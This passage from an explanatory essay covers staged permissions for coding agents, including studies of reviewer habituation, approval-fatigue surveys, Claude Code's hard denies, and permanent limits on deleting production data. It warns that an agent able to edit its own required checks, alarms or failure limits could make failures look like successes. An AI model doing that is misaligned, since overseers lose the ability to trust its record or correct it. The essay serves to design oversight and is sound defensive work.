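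Reviews of pull requests show a similar trend, but the cause is less certain. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on open-source projects over seven months. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient overall.

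Yu and colleagues think habit best explains the pattern. They argue that reviewers with good reason to trust the agents would approve more changes but inspect them just as closely. The drop in comments doesn't prove that reviewers became less careful, because better changes give a careful reviewer less to comment on. The agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues didn't directly measure whether the agents' code improved, so the data could fit growing trust, habit or both.

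The shop could test whether its reviewers still catch faults by copying the method of Anthropic's experiment. Every few weeks, it would add a change with a known fault to the reviewer's queue, in a copy of the system where approval has no effect. If reviewers keep finding the faults and the agent's live record stays clean, both are good evidence for a promotion. If they approve the faulty changes too, their earlier approvals can't count towards one. It would also help to rotate reviewers and have a second person examine long unbroken runs of approvals, as Yu and colleagues suggest.

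Personal preference may play too large a part in how much freedom agents get. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that autonomy varied more between developers than between activities. Risk varies with the activity, so autonomy in production should too. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved some kind of agent action without looking closely. The respondents were not a representative sample, but the finding suggests that it is risky for a team to rely on one careful engineer.

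More than half of the survey's responses about granting more autonomy asked for agents whose actions people can limit, observe or reverse. The ladder lets people do all three, and it takes the decision away from the person who would otherwise have to click to approve.

### Powers that no record should unlock

Extending permission in stages can encourage the gradual escalation that Barnes and colleagues warned about. One response is to decide at the start that the agent will never be given some powers, however good its record.

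Deleting production data is an obvious candidate for a permission the agent never gets, because no practical trial can show that the risk is low enough. Changing the gates is another, because an agent that can edit a required check, an alarm or the failure limit can make later failures look like successes. Its record would stop being evidence, and the automatic demotion might never happen. This applies even if the agent edits a check with good intentions, because the team would be using the new check to judge whether the edit was right.

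Claude Code's auto mode has a similar category, which Anthropic calls hard denies. For example, its classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, and companies can add their own rules. To take a denied action, a person has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Claude Code also temporarily returns to asking for manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

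The argument against permanent limits is that people make these mistakes too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in human approval contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the action's effect clear. Requiring approval may add little protection if a reviewer rejects only 13.6% of dangerous commands. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier alone blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers would have stopped only six of the 116 it missed.

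Reviewers' low catch rate is a good argument against relying on approval clicks, but not for letting the agent delete data without approval. Suppose an agent makes one mistaken deletion in every 10,000 requests. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of them reduces the rate to about one in 11,600. A 48-hour delay that lets somebody cancel 95% of them reduces it to one in 200,000, and it works the same way for mistakes made by people. The shop would gain far more from the delay and a separate backup than from a long queue of approvals. It would still want a person to authorise a rare large deletion, because someone deciding one unusual case with the evidence in front of them is better placed than a tester facing the fiftieth prompt of the day. Even Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production.

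An agent might eventually build up a convincing record in simulation, where 1,000 deletion requests a day would bring it to 300,000 in ten months instead of 144 years. But the bound would cover only the situations in the simulation, which would probably not include the forgotten token or mislabelled database that causes the real accident. Such a record could still justify adding the agent as a second check on deletions that people request, without letting it delete anything alone.

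Permanent limits need not prevent routine work. The shop has to delete abandoned shopping baskets, for example, and nobody needs to approve each deletion. A scheduled program can delete baskets older than 90 days, using an account that has no access to order or customer data. The agent can propose a change to that program, and a person decides whether to accept it.
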